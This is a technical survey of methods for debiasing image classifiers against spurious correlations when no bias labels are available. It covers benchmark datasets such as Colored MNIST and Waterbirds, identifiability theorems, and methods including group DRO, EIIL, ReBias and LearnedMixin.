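# Debiasing classifiers without bias labels or bias-free samples: the families of methods and the assumptions they rely on

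## What a biased dataset is, and what the methods must do without

Debiasing means training a classifier not to rely on cues that merely accompany the right answer in the training data. A network can learn to recognise cows by the grass they stand on, and then fail on a cow in the desert. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, survey the research on this failure, which is also called spurious correlations, shortcut learning, simplicity bias or group robustness. They cite pneumonia detectors that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. The problem is hardest when nobody has recorded which cue is misleading and almost every training example fits the misleading pattern.

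The usual small example is Colored MNIST, which is based on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 grey images for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) chose ten colours at random and paired one with each digit. In the harshest version, 99.5% of the training images have their digit's colour, with a little noise in the shade, and the remaining 0.5%, about 300 images, have one of the other nine colours.

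Suppose a model ignores shape and predicts the digit that usually appears in each colour. It gets 99.5% of the training images right. It would do about as well on held-out images coloured in the same way, so the usual practice of splitting one dataset into training and test sets would not reveal the problem. The same model gets only 10% right on a test set where every digit appears equally often in every colour.

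Real networks do somewhat better than that. Nam and colleagues trained a small network in the ordinary way on the 99.5% version. It scored 35.34% on test images with colours distributed evenly across the classes, and 28.15% on the test images whose colour was not the usual one for their class. Usually coloured images make up a tenth of the test set, so if the network gets practically all of them right, its total should be 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 28.15, or about 35.3%, which matches the measured score. So about ten of the 35 points come from images on which colour alone gives the right answer.

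### Terms

The shape of the digit is the *signal*, the cue that defines the task. The colour is the *bias attribute*, a cue that accompanies the label in the training data but does not define it. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020) give a test for distinguishing them, which is that changing the bias attribute must not change the correct label. A frog moved from a swamp to a desert is still a frog. Applying the test requires knowledge of the task that labelled images alone do not supply, and a theorem in the next section makes this exact.

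Nam and colleagues call a dataset biased when the bias attribute $b$ leaves almost no uncertainty about the label $y$ ($H(y \mid b) \approx 0$) and a classifier could settle on an unintended decision rule, such as "red means zero". A training sample that this rule classifies correctly is *bias-aligned*. Jung, Shim and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, call a sample that it misclassifies *bias-free*. Many papers call these samples "bias-conflicting", and Kim, Lee and Choo (2021), in *BiaSwap*, call them "bias-contrary". The term "bias-free" can mislead because such a sample still has a colour or a background, just not the usual one for its class.

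The *bias-free share* is the percentage of training samples that are bias-free. Some papers report it the other way round, so 99.5% aligned and a bias-free share of 0.5% describe the same data. At 0% the bias attribute predicts the label perfectly. *Plain training* means minimising the average loss with no debiasing at all; papers write "vanilla" or ERM, for empirical risk minimisation. Its accuracy on evenly coloured digits depends heavily on the share. Nam and colleagues measured 77.63% at a share of 5%, 62.29% at 2%, 50.34% at 1% and 35.34% at 0.5%. Jung and colleagues deleted the last bias-free images as well and got 12.53%, close to the 10% of the pure colour rule. (Their figure at 0.5% was 39.12%, with a different training set-up, so numbers from different papers do not line up exactly.)

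A *bias label* is an annotation that gives one sample's value of the bias attribute, such as "this 7 is green". A *group* is all the samples that share one class and one value of the bias attribute. Green sevens are one of the hundred groups in Colored MNIST.

### The datasets

Five image datasets come up again and again.

- Colored MNIST has the digit as label and colour as bias attribute, as above.
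- Corrupted CIFAR-10 starts from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten object classes, 50,000 of them for training. Each class has a usual corruption, such as snow, frost, fog or pixelation. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, used both this dataset and Colored MNIST at bias-free shares of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, and later papers have kept to those steps.
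- BFFHQ consists of photographs of faces, with age as the label and gender as the bias attribute. Most of the women are young (10 to 29) and most of the men are old (40 to 59). The usual bias-free share is 0.5%.
- BAR, for "biased action recognition", has six actions, each with a typical place: climbing on a rock wall, diving underwater, fishing on the water's surface, racing on a paved track, throwing on a playing field, pole vaulting against the sky. Paid workers sorted the photographs, 1,941 with the typical place into the training set and 654 without it into the test set. The original training set should therefore hold almost no bias-free images, apart from sorting mistakes.
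- Waterbirds pastes photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird, the bias attribute is a water or land background, and 95% of the training birds of each kind have the matching background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it with 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land.

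Average accuracy can hide the failure. On Waterbirds, plain training reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group in that average by its size in the training set, so a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose little more than one percentage point.

Two measures avoid this. *Unbiased accuracy* is accuracy on a test set in which the bias attribute and the label are unrelated, usually because every combination appears equally often. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group where the model does worst, $\min_{g} \mathrm{Acc}_g$ over all groups $g$. Worst-group accuracy is stricter, and the difference matters most when there are few classes. In a balanced two-class test set, half of the images are bias-aligned, so a model that relies only on the bias attribute has 50% unbiased accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy.

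For this reason Lee and colleagues, and later Jung and colleagues, dropped the aligned images from the BFFHQ test set, leaving only young men and old women. Random guessing would score 50% on that test, and a lower score means that the model is relying on gender. Plain training at a bias-free share of 0% scored 37.93%. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports the same pattern for existing debiasing methods at 0%, with very high accuracy on aligned images and often below-chance accuracy on bias-free ones.

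### When a bias does harm

A strong correlation in the training data is not enough to spoil a classifier. Nam and colleagues showed this by swapping which of two cues, digit or colour, was the label and which was the bias attribute, with 99% of the training images aligned in both cases. When the digit was the label, plain training reached 50.34% unbiased accuracy, against 96.41% for a network trained on unbiased data. When the colour was the label, it reached 99.97%, against 100.0%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, training on biased data similarly reduced accuracy at recognising the object from 80.00% to 22.72%, but accuracy at recognising the corruption only from 99.62% to 98.34%.

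They call a bias *malignant* if training on the biased data lowers accuracy on unbiased data, and *benign* if it does not. In their account, a bias is malignant when its cue is easier to learn than the signal, because the network learns to use whichever cue more easily predicts the training labels.

The definition covers only the damage, so the explanation that the bias is easier to learn needs separate evidence. The same experiment gives some support: after unbiased training, networks identified the colour and the corruption almost perfectly but did worse on the digit and far worse on the object, roughly as the explanation predicts. Directly varying how easy the bias was gave less clear results. Across four levels of corruption severity, plain training's unbiased accuracy fell from 35.37% at the first level to 22.72% at the fourth. But more severe corruption also hides the object, so the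 fall could come as much from the object being harder to recognise as from the corruption being easier. Varying the colour noise in Colored MNIST made little difference to accuracy, which stayed near 50%, probably because the ten colours remained easy to tell apart at every setting.

The explanation still looks right as a rule of thumb, and several families of methods depend on it. Relying on it is safer than it first appears, since a bias much harder to learn than the signal would not have misled plain training. Malignancy comes in degrees, though, and Jung and colleagues found gender in BFFHQ a milder case than colour in Colored MNIST. It also depends on the network, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, because the features a model tends to learn can change with its architecture and even with its random starting weights.

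### What help a method may have

Li and colleagues sort debiasing methods into those that need somebody to specify the bias and those that infer it from assumptions about how networks learn. In practice, the amount of help methods receive also varies within these two groups, and comparisons between methods mean little without knowing what help each one had.

Methods have the most information about the bias when every training sample has a bias label. The standard method in this case is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). It computes the loss for each group and minimises the largest of these losses instead of the average loss. During training, it raises the weight of groups with high loss, so the network's updates come mostly from the groups on which it currently performs worst.

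On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods and found that worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% with plain training to 91.4% with group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Group DRO needed strong regularisation to achieve this, either a heavy penalty on large weights or early stopping. Without it, a big network trained to the end fits every training image, so even the largest group loss is near zero and group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce.

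Bias labels can help even when they are imperfect. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where hair colour is the target and gender is the bias attribute, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels with labels for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with plain training.

But bias labels have to cover the cue that the network actually uses, and Li and colleagues warn that the annotated attribute may be a different one. Labels on the training set also don't help group DRO when none of the training samples are bias-free, because the groups for those samples are empty and the bias labels add no information beyond the class labels.

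A second arrangement leaves the training set unlabelled but puts bias labels on a smaller validation set, which researchers use to choose settings such as the learning rate or the stopping point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and noted that many methods advertised as working without bias labels still rely on this kind of tuning. These labels help a lot. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) reports results for two methods that have bias labels only on the validation set. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to training samples with high loss, reaches 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the network's last layer on group-balanced data, reaches 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of group DRO, which has bias labels on both sets.

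Part of the reason is how Waterbirds is built. Sagawa and colleagues balanced its validation set on purpose, and they warn that an ordinary validation set would be as skewed as the training data and would make tuning noisier. About 600 of the 1,199 validation images are therefore bias-free, compared with roughly 240 in the whole training set. The validation images also have bias labels, which the methods do without in training. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst *class* instead, which needs no bias labels, worked surprisingly well.

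Instead of labels, a method may use knowledge of the kind of bias. For example, its designers may know that image classifiers rely on texture without being able to list all textures or label them in each image. Bahng and colleagues argue that this is often the realistic situation, because it is easier to design a model that can use little besides texture than to define texture. The risk is that the dataset has a different kind of bias.

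A newer form of the same help is a text description that a person or a language model supplies to steer a large pretrained image model. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested it on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object correlate with the type of car. One method reached 3.23% worst-group accuracy with a description from a language model and 17.74% with the correct description, supplied by the researchers. A simple classifier trained on the same features without debiasing reached 38.71%.

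Many methods need no bias labels or description of the bias, only a training set that contains some unmarked bias-free samples. The method has to find these samples or use them without identifying them. The best-known example is Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to samples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. Nam and colleagues justify the requirement by arguing that real datasets do contain bias-free samples. That is plausible for most data collected in the wild, but a dataset can meet this condition with very few of them. When 0.5% of Colored MNIST is bias-free, the method must pick out about thirty images from the six thousand for each digit.

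Without any of this help, the bias-free share is 0% and no one has provided any information about the bias. Jung and colleagues found that, in this setting, methods built to exploit bias-free samples do about as well as plain training. They made the 0% datasets by deleting the bias-free images from the 0.5% versions, so the setting is more a stress test than an example of typical data, although the original BAR dataset comes close to it. A method that works in this setting must get its information about the signal from a further assumption or from outside the training set.

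The families below differ mainly in which of these they need. The right-hand column gives the presumption on which each one stands or falls.

| Family | What it needs | Central presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary models for a known kind of bias | Knowledge of the kind of bias | A deliberately limited model captures the bias and little of the signal |
| Augmentation that scrambles texture | Knowledge that the bias is texture | The signal survives when the texture changes |
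| Selection of bias-free samples by a biased model's errors | Unmarked bias-free samples | The network learns the bias first, so its errors fall on bias-free samples |
| Inferred groups | Unmarked bias-free samples | The bias divides each class in a way that shows in features or errors |
| Synthetic bias-free samples | Some unmarked bias-free samples for swapping; none for some image translation | The procedure changes the bias attribute and leaves the signal intact |
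| Outside information | A pretrained model, a description or extra data | The outside source identifies the right cue and does not share the bias |

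## Why the training data alone cannot say which cue is the bias

In Colored MNIST with a bias-free share of 0%, each digit has its own colour. Every 7 is green, for example, and no other digit is. A rule based only on colour and a rule based only on shape both classify every training image correctly, with zero loss. Reweighting the images or collecting more of the same kind therefore cannot separate the two rules, because nothing in the data shows which one is the task and which is a shortcut.

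Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, put this formally. Write $X_{ij}$ for an image with colour $i$ and shape $j$. Its label is $i$ if the task is colour and $j$ if the task is shape. A training set that contains only the images $X_{ii}$, which they call a diagonal dataset, has the same labels under both tasks. Let $\Theta_{\text{colour}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{shape}}$ be the sets of network weights that solve each task on all combinations, and $\Theta_{\text{diag}}$ the weights that fit the diagonal training set. Then

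$$\Theta_{\text{colour}} \subset \Theta_{\text{diag}}, \qquad \Theta_{\text{shape}} \subset \Theta_{\text{diag}}, \qquad \Theta_{\text{colour}} \cap \Theta_{\text{shape}} = \emptyset.$$

Any network that solves either task fits the training data, but no network can solve both, because the tasks require different answers for an image with the third colour and the seventh shape.

When several cues predict the label equally well, networks still consistently rely on some more than others. Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network (feed-forward, convolutional and Vision Transformer) on simple figures whose colour, scale, shape and orientation all matched the label. Over ten random initialisations, all three kinds relied mainly on colour, and when colour no longer matched the label, they relied mainly on scale. On photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender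 or age. Because the cues in each experiment were equally predictive, this ordering came from the networks. Scimeca and colleagues' explanation is that simpler rules, meaning those with a short description, take up a larger part of the space of possible weights.

This kind of preference is not evidence about the task, and it can change while the data stay the same. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the standard activation function, which transforms each unit's output, with learned functions. Different activation functions steered the networks towards different image features.

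The amount of training data also affects which cue a network learns. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest total description of a rule and of the labels given that rule. A network then favours a complex cue over a simpler one only when the complex cue shortens the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the rule. If they are right, a network never favours shape at 0%, because colour already predicts every label. At 0.5%, the number of labels that colour gets wrong grows with the dataset, so enough data should favour shape. But Kasetty and colleagues also find regimes where more data leads networks to pick up complex cues that are unreliable.

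### Some bias-free samples do not settle it

A bias-free image is evidence against the colour rule only if its label is correct. Consider a 3 in the green of the 7s, labelled 3. If the task were to classify colour, this image would belong to class 7 and its label would be wrong. The 300 bias-free images in the 99.5% version of Colored MNIST could therefore be images with unusual colours or images with labelling errors, and a procedure that removes suspected labelling errors might well discard the images that a debiasing method needs. Labelling errors are a far-fetched explanation for handwritten digits, but only because people know what digits are and how such datasets get their labels, which can't be learned from the images and labels alone.

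*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where both readings are plausible and bias-free samples are plentiful. It has two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a binary label $Y$. The data come in equal parts from two *environments*, meaning two sources or sets of conditions, such as two hospitals, but nobody has recorded which environment each sample came from. Either of two processes could have produced the data.

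- $X_1$ is the stable feature. It is a fair coin flip, and $Y$ agrees with it 75% of the time in both environments. $X_2$ then copies $Y$ 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, which averages to 85%.
- $X_2$ is the stable feature. It is a fair coin flip, and $Y$ agrees with it 85% of the time in both environments. $X_1$ then copies $Y$ 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, which averages to 75%.

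In each process the unstable feature depends on $Y$ alone, so the chance of any combination is the product of the two agreement rates.

| Which features agree with $Y$ | If $X_1$ is stable | If $X_2$ is stable | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| Only $X_1$ | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Only $X_2$ | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

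The two columns of products differ only in the order of the factors, so even an infinite sample would not distinguish the two processes, although the two features disagree in 32.5% of cases. The share of bias-free samples depends on the process: it is 15% if $X_2$ is the bias attribute and 25% if $X_1$ is.

The environment index would resolve this, because anyone who had it could compute the agreement rates within each environment and see that only one feature has the same rate in both. Pooling the data averages the rates across environments, which hides this difference.

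### The theorem

Lin and colleagues prove that the example is not a special case. In their setting, the features $X_v$ are invariant and the features $X_s$ are spurious, which correspond to the signal and the bias attribute. The label is $Y = g(X_v, \varepsilon)$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $X_v$. The observed input $X = q(X_v, X_s)$ scrambles the features without losing information. The training distribution is a mixture over environments $e$ with unrecorded index,

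$$P(X,Y) = \sum_e \alpha_e\, P(X^e, Y^e).$$

The invariant features here are the direct causes of $Y$, because the probability of $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same under any intervention except one on $Y$ itself. This definition fits human labelling reasonably well, since an annotator's label depends on the bird and not on the background.

Theorem 1 covers any such $P(X,Y)$ with $P(X_s, Y) \neq 0$. It states that a second pair of features, with $X'_v$ now invariant and $X'_s$ spurious, produces exactly the same distribution once suitable noise is added, and that this pair satisfies

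$$X'_v \cap X_s \neq \emptyset, \qquad X'_v \neq X_v.$$

Every pooled dataset has a second causal explanation that fits it equally well, in which at least part of the bias attribute is a cause of the label.

The proof relies on the fact that a joint distribution can be factorised in any order. With one feature of each kind,

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\, P(Y \mid X_s)\, P(X_v \mid Y, X_s).$$

The right-hand side can be read as a procedure that draws the colour, then a label given the colour, then a shape given both, with independent random numbers supplying the noise at each step. If the signal has several components, the proof exchanges only one of them for the bias attribute.

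The proof is short because the second explanation only has to reproduce the distribution. It can be as contrived as treating Colored MNIST as a colour task with 0.5% wrong labels, so the theorem does not show how often a real dataset has two *plausible* explanations. The theorem rules out any method that needs only the pooled inputs and labels and succeeds whichever explanation is true. A method can still work under a further assumption. For example, one that always relies on the harder cue will succeed on every dataset in which the harder cue is the signal.

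### Reversing the roles of colour and shape

Lin and colleagues tested this with an image dataset for each process. The first, CMNIST, is a two-class relative of the ten-colour dataset described earlier. The digit's shape is the stable cue and agrees with the label 75% of the time, while its colour, red or green, is the unstable cue. In the second dataset, MCOLOR, colour is the stable cue and agrees with the label 85% of the time, while the shape's agreement with the label varies with the environment. In both test sets the unstable cue agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so a model that relies on it scores far below chance.

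The comparison covered plain training, Learning from Failure (the reweighting method mentioned earlier), environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM). EIIL infers the environments from the behaviour of a plainly trained model. IRM searches for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment, and it was the only method given the true environments.

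| Method | True environments given | CMNIST test accuracy | MCOLOR test accuracy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% | 94.6 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% | 95.4 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% | 85.0 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% | 151.1 |

On CMNIST alone, EIIL looks like a solution, since it matches IRM without the environments. On MCOLOR it ends up nearly 70 points behind.

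The CMNIST and MCOLOR training sets have the same pooled distribution, so a method that is not given the environments should learn about the same rule from both. A rule that follows shape perfectly scores 75% on the CMNIST test set and 10% on MCOLOR's, a total of 85 points, while a rule that follows colour scores 10% and 85%, a total of 95. The method's total should therefore be near 85 or 95. EIIL's is 85.0, and the totals for plain training and Learning from Failure are within half a point of 95. EIIL's training accuracy was similar on the two datasets, 72.5% on CMNIST and 74.0% on MCOLOR, so it could not have been used to predict a poor test score.

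Plain training already does well on MCOLOR, where the bias is close to benign, so there is little for a debiasing method to fix. But a practitioner can find this out only by testing on data where the two cues do not occur together, with trusted labels, and such data are outside information. Without them, a practitioner who applied EIIL just in case would have lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 17.8%. Learning from Failure would have lowered it by only about six points, though it also gained only about seven on CMNIST, where help was needed.

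*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021), which introduced EIIL, had already found the same weakness without changing the task. It varied the share of wrong labels in CMNIST, which is 25% in the standard version. With more than 20% wrong labels, colour predicts the training label better than shape does, plain training relies on colour, and EIIL does at least as well as IRM. With less than 10%, shape is the better predictor, plain training does well, and EIIL fails. EIIL did well at every noise level when a hand-written colour classifier replaced the plainly trained model, so the procedure works if someone identifies the bias for it.

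### What later results add

Research since 2022 has asked what would be enough to make the signal *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data would determine it. Knowing the environments is not always enough. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a linear model with Gaussian noise in which the bias features equal $\mu^{(e)} Y$ plus noise in environment $e$. If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every environment, no sample size identifies the signal. When the environments do differ, the number of samples needed per environment grows as

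$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $k$ of the $d$ dimensions carry the signal, $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments and $\gamma$ measures how much they differ. Halving the difference quadruples the samples needed. The formula also assumes that the environments differ along every direction of the bias. In a simulation, the share of truly stable features among those selected rose from 20% at $\gamma = 0.1$ to 100% at $\gamma = 0.6$. Their default set-up has 4 stable features out of 20, so 20% is what random selection would give.

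Zhou and colleagues also construct cases where exhaustive search finds the signal from a moderate number of samples but no fast algorithm can, assuming that a certain sparse-recovery problem is hard. This is a worst-case result.

The number of environments can also matter. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives simulated examples with two features in which two labelled environments leave two candidate sets of invariant features and a third environment rules one out. Environment information can help even without an explicit debiasing step. In *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, Xu (2024) proves for matrix sensing, a simplified problem, that gradient descent with large steps and large batches reaches the invariant solution when it is run on one environment after another. The same training on pooled data also learns the spurious signal.

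Other researchers have looked for substitutes for the environment labels. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) prove a version of the impossibility for graphs such as molecules, where one subgraph determines the label and another correlates with it. They then propose two conditions: the correlation between the second subgraph and the label must vary across environments, and the two subgraphs must never be equally strongly associated with the label.

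The two conditions are not sufficient on their own. In both processes of the two-feature example, the unstable feature varies between environments, and $X_2$ agrees with $Y$ more often than $X_1$ does in every environment, so both processes meet both conditions and still produce the same data. Chen and colleagues write that the second condition resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues. The condition excludes ties, but the two-feature example has no ties to exclude. The identification theorem of Chen and colleagues also requires that the training data have been split into subsets between which the *bias* varies, and choosing such a split needs the information that pooled data lack.

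With three classes and the misleading subgraph more strongly tied to the label, their method reached 72.50%, against 46.23% for the best earlier method and 78.38% for their best-case reference model. But none of their synthetic datasets swaps the roles of the two subgraphs, as MCOLOR does for colour and shape, so the method may owe part of its success to a preference that happened to suit those datasets.

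*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) offers a more substantial way around this limit. It assumes that some part of the input is independent of the label but related to every spurious feature. In a photograph, this might be the lighting, if it affects the background and is unrelated to the kind of bird. This part can replace the missing environment index, and the paper proves that the signal is then identifiable. The result is consistent with Theorem 1 because the assumption restricts the data. The two-feature example does not satisfy it, since both features depend on $Y$.

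Independence from the label can be measured, which makes this assumption easier to check than most, but nobody can verify a relation to every spurious feature without knowing what those features are. The proof also requires *faithfulness*, meaning that no independence in the data arises because effects happen to cancel. The two-feature example shows how this can fail. $X_1$ and $X_2$ agree 67.5% of the time for either label, so whether they agree is independent of $Y$. But once $X_1$ is known, whether they agree reveals $X_2$ and so carries information about $Y$.

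Tan and colleagues had mixed results on faces. The task was to recognise smiling, with gender as the bias attribute, and plain training reached 47.58% in the worst test environment. The version of their method that learns the independent part raised this to 60.32%, but the version that selects it from existing features scored 45.67%. IRM with known environments reached 75.03%. Lin and colleagues propose adding a variable recorded alongside the data, such as time or place.

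None of these results removes the need for an assumption, so how well a debiasing method works depends on whether its own assumption holds. EIIL and Learning from Failure assume that the first model relies heavily or entirely on the bias, as Lin and colleagues point out. *Complexity Matters* (2024) states more specifically that two-stage methods assume the network learns the bias in a separate, earlier phase than the signal, which holds when the bias is trivial to learn by comparison. It helps to know what a method assumes, whether anyone can check that on the dataset at hand, and how much accuracy is lost if the assumption is false. Checking usually requires at least a few samples with bias labels, which are not available in the strictest setting.

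## Auxiliary models designed to capture a known kind of bias

When the designer knows the kind of bias, an auxiliary model can take the place of bias labels. This second network trains on the same class labels as the main network, but its access to the input is so limited that it can use little besides the bias. The method then discourages the main network from relying on what the auxiliary model learned.

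The kind of bias determines how the auxiliary model's input or architecture is restricted. For texture in photographs, Bahng and colleagues use BagNet18, a version of the common image network ResNet18 with many of its 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters. Each of its features depends on a patch 43 pixels wide, compared with 435 for ResNet18, so it can detect fur or water but hardly the outline of an animal. For video, they use a network that processes each frame separately, so it cannot detect movement. In visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about an image, the auxiliary model receives only the question.

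The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls the biases that suit this approach "myopic", meaning that a short-sighted model can exploit them. The approach also requires a way to restrict a model so that it can recognise the biased feature but not the intended one. This is plausible for texture bias but much less so for gender bias in the BFFHQ face dataset, because no obvious restriction would let a network recognise gender but not age.

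### Recall and precision

Let $G$ be the set of networks that the auxiliary model comes from, such as all networks with the BagNet18 architecture. Let $X$ be the input, $B$ the bias attribute and $S$ the signal. Bahng and colleagues give two conditions for a good $G$.

- *Recall*: for every joint distribution $p(B, X)$, some $g \in G$ satisfies $g(X) \approx p(B \mid X)$. In other words, $G$ contains a network that captures the bias.
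- *Precision*: every $g \in G$ satisfies $g(X) \perp S \mid B$. Given the bias attribute, the network's output carries no further information about the signal.

If the auxiliary model misses a bias (a failure of recall), the main model can keep relying on it, and may rely on it more if the method steers it away from some other cue. If the auxiliary model also captures useful signal (a failure of precision), the method treats that signal as bias and the main model loses part of it.

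Bahng and colleagues call the conditions conceptual tools and do not expect a real $G$ to meet them exactly. Even their simplest one does not quite meet them. Their Biased MNIST dataset has white digits on coloured backgrounds, and the auxiliary model for it has only 1×1 filters, whose outputs it averages over the image. This network cannot recognise a shape, but it can measure how much of the image is white, and a 1 has fewer white pixels than an 8. Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, repeated the experiments and found that the network's unbiased accuracy was 10%, which is chance level, when at least 98% of the training images had their digit's usual colour, and 15.51% when only 85% did. Colour is useless on that test set, so the extra accuracy must come from the digit.

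### How ReBias works

Bahng and colleagues' method, ReBias, trains the main model $f$ and the auxiliary model $g$ side by side and penalises $f$ when its outputs depend statistically on those of $g$. Ordinary correlation would be too weak a measure, since two quantities can be uncorrelated and still determine each other in a non-linear way. ReBias uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC),

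$$\mathrm{HSIC}(U,V) = \lVert C_{UV} \rVert_{\mathrm{HS}}^2 .$$

Here $C_{UV}$ is the covariance between $U$ and $V$ after a kernel, a measure of similarity, maps each into an infinite-dimensional space. The norm sums the squares of the entries of $C_{UV}$. With the kernel ReBias uses, HSIC is zero exactly when $U$ and $V$ are independent.

In practice, the computation compares pairs of images. For a batch of $m$ images, let $\tilde f_{ij}$ be the similarity between $f$'s outputs for images $i$ and $j$, minus the average similarity for image $i$, and define $\tilde g_{ij}$ in the same way. A simple estimate is then

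$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(f,g) = \frac{1}{(m-1)^2} \sum_{i,j} \tilde f_{ij}\, \tilde g_{ij},$$

which is large when the two models treat the same pairs as alike. (For training, ReBias uses a version without this estimate's statistical bias.) Suppose that $g$ gives nearly the same output for a 3 and a 7 on green backgrounds. The penalty falls if $f$ separates them. It also falls if $f$ gives similar outputs for a green 7 and a red 7, which $g$ separates. Both changes favour shape over colour. But the penalty also favours separating two green sevens, which is wrong, so the classification loss has to hold it in check.

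With $\mathcal{L}$ for the classification loss, the full objective is

$$\min_{f} \Big\{ \mathcal{L}(f) + \lambda \max_{g \in G} \big( \mathrm{HSIC}(f,g) - \lambda_g \mathcal{L}(g) \big) \Big\}.$$

For each batch, training alternates between two updates:

1. Hold $g$ fixed and change $f$ to reduce its classification loss plus $\lambda$ times the HSIC.
2. Hold $f$ fixed and change $g$ to reduce its own classification loss while *increasing* the HSIC.

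Bahng and colleagues set both weights to 1 throughout and use only $f$ after training. Without the second update, $f$ could differ from one particular $g$ while still relying on colour in a way that another network in $G$ could reproduce. Mucsányi and colleagues describe $g$ as continually catching up with $f$ while $f$ runs away, until $f$ computes something that no network in $G$ can match.

For linear models, independence has a simple geometric meaning. If $f(x) = w_f^\top x$ and $g(x) = w_g^\top x$, and the inputs follow a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, Bahng and colleagues prove that the outputs are independent exactly when

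$$w_f^\top \Sigma\, w_g = 0 .$$

When the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this means that the two weight vectors are perpendicular.

Features in a biased dataset are correlated, which limits what the penalty can achieve. If a bias feature $B$ and a signal feature $S$ both have variance 1 and their correlation is $r$, and $g$ uses only $B$, then $f$ is independent of $g$ only if it computes a multiple of $S - rB$, the part of the signal that the bias does not predict. This part shrinks to zero as $r$ approaches 1. More generally, two models that both classify every training image correctly cannot be independent, because each model's output determines the label and so gives information about the other's output. On such data, ReBias can reduce the dependence between the models but cannot eliminate it without losing accuracy.

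Pushing a classifier away from the auxiliary models can still be enough when the bias predicts the label perfectly in the training data. Bahng and colleagues trained a small network on such data, using two-dimensional points in three classes. The network reached 55% accuracy on unbiased data with plain training and 89% with ReBias. The auxiliary models in this experiment received only the bias coordinate as input, which guaranteed precision because they could capture nothing but the bias.

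### HEX, LearnedMixin and RUBi

Three methods from 2019 use the designer's knowledge differently. HEX, by Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, captures texture with a trainable version of the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a classical tool that counts how often a pixel of one brightness lies next to a pixel of another. The network's last layer produces outputs $F_A$ from image features and texture features together, and outputs $F_G$ from the texture features alone. Training then uses

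$$F_L = \big(I - F_G (F_G^\top F_G)^{-1} F_G^\top\big) F_A,$$

which is what remains of $F_A$ after a linear regression on $F_G$. HEX therefore removes only linear dependence, and it removes all of it, whereas ReBias penalises every kind of dependence by a limited amount.

LearnedMixin, by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, leaves the main model's features alone and combines the two models' predictions during training. If $p$ holds the main model's class probabilities and $b$ those of an already trained auxiliary model, the simplest version, a *product of experts*, computes the loss on

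$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b).$$

Suppose the auxiliary model gives every green image a 99% probability of being a 7 and spreads the rest evenly over the other digits. For a green 7, the product is already right, so learning that green means 7 barely reduces the loss. For a green 3, the main model has to rate 3 about 900 times as likely as 7 for the product to give the two digits equal probability, and the loss stays high until then.

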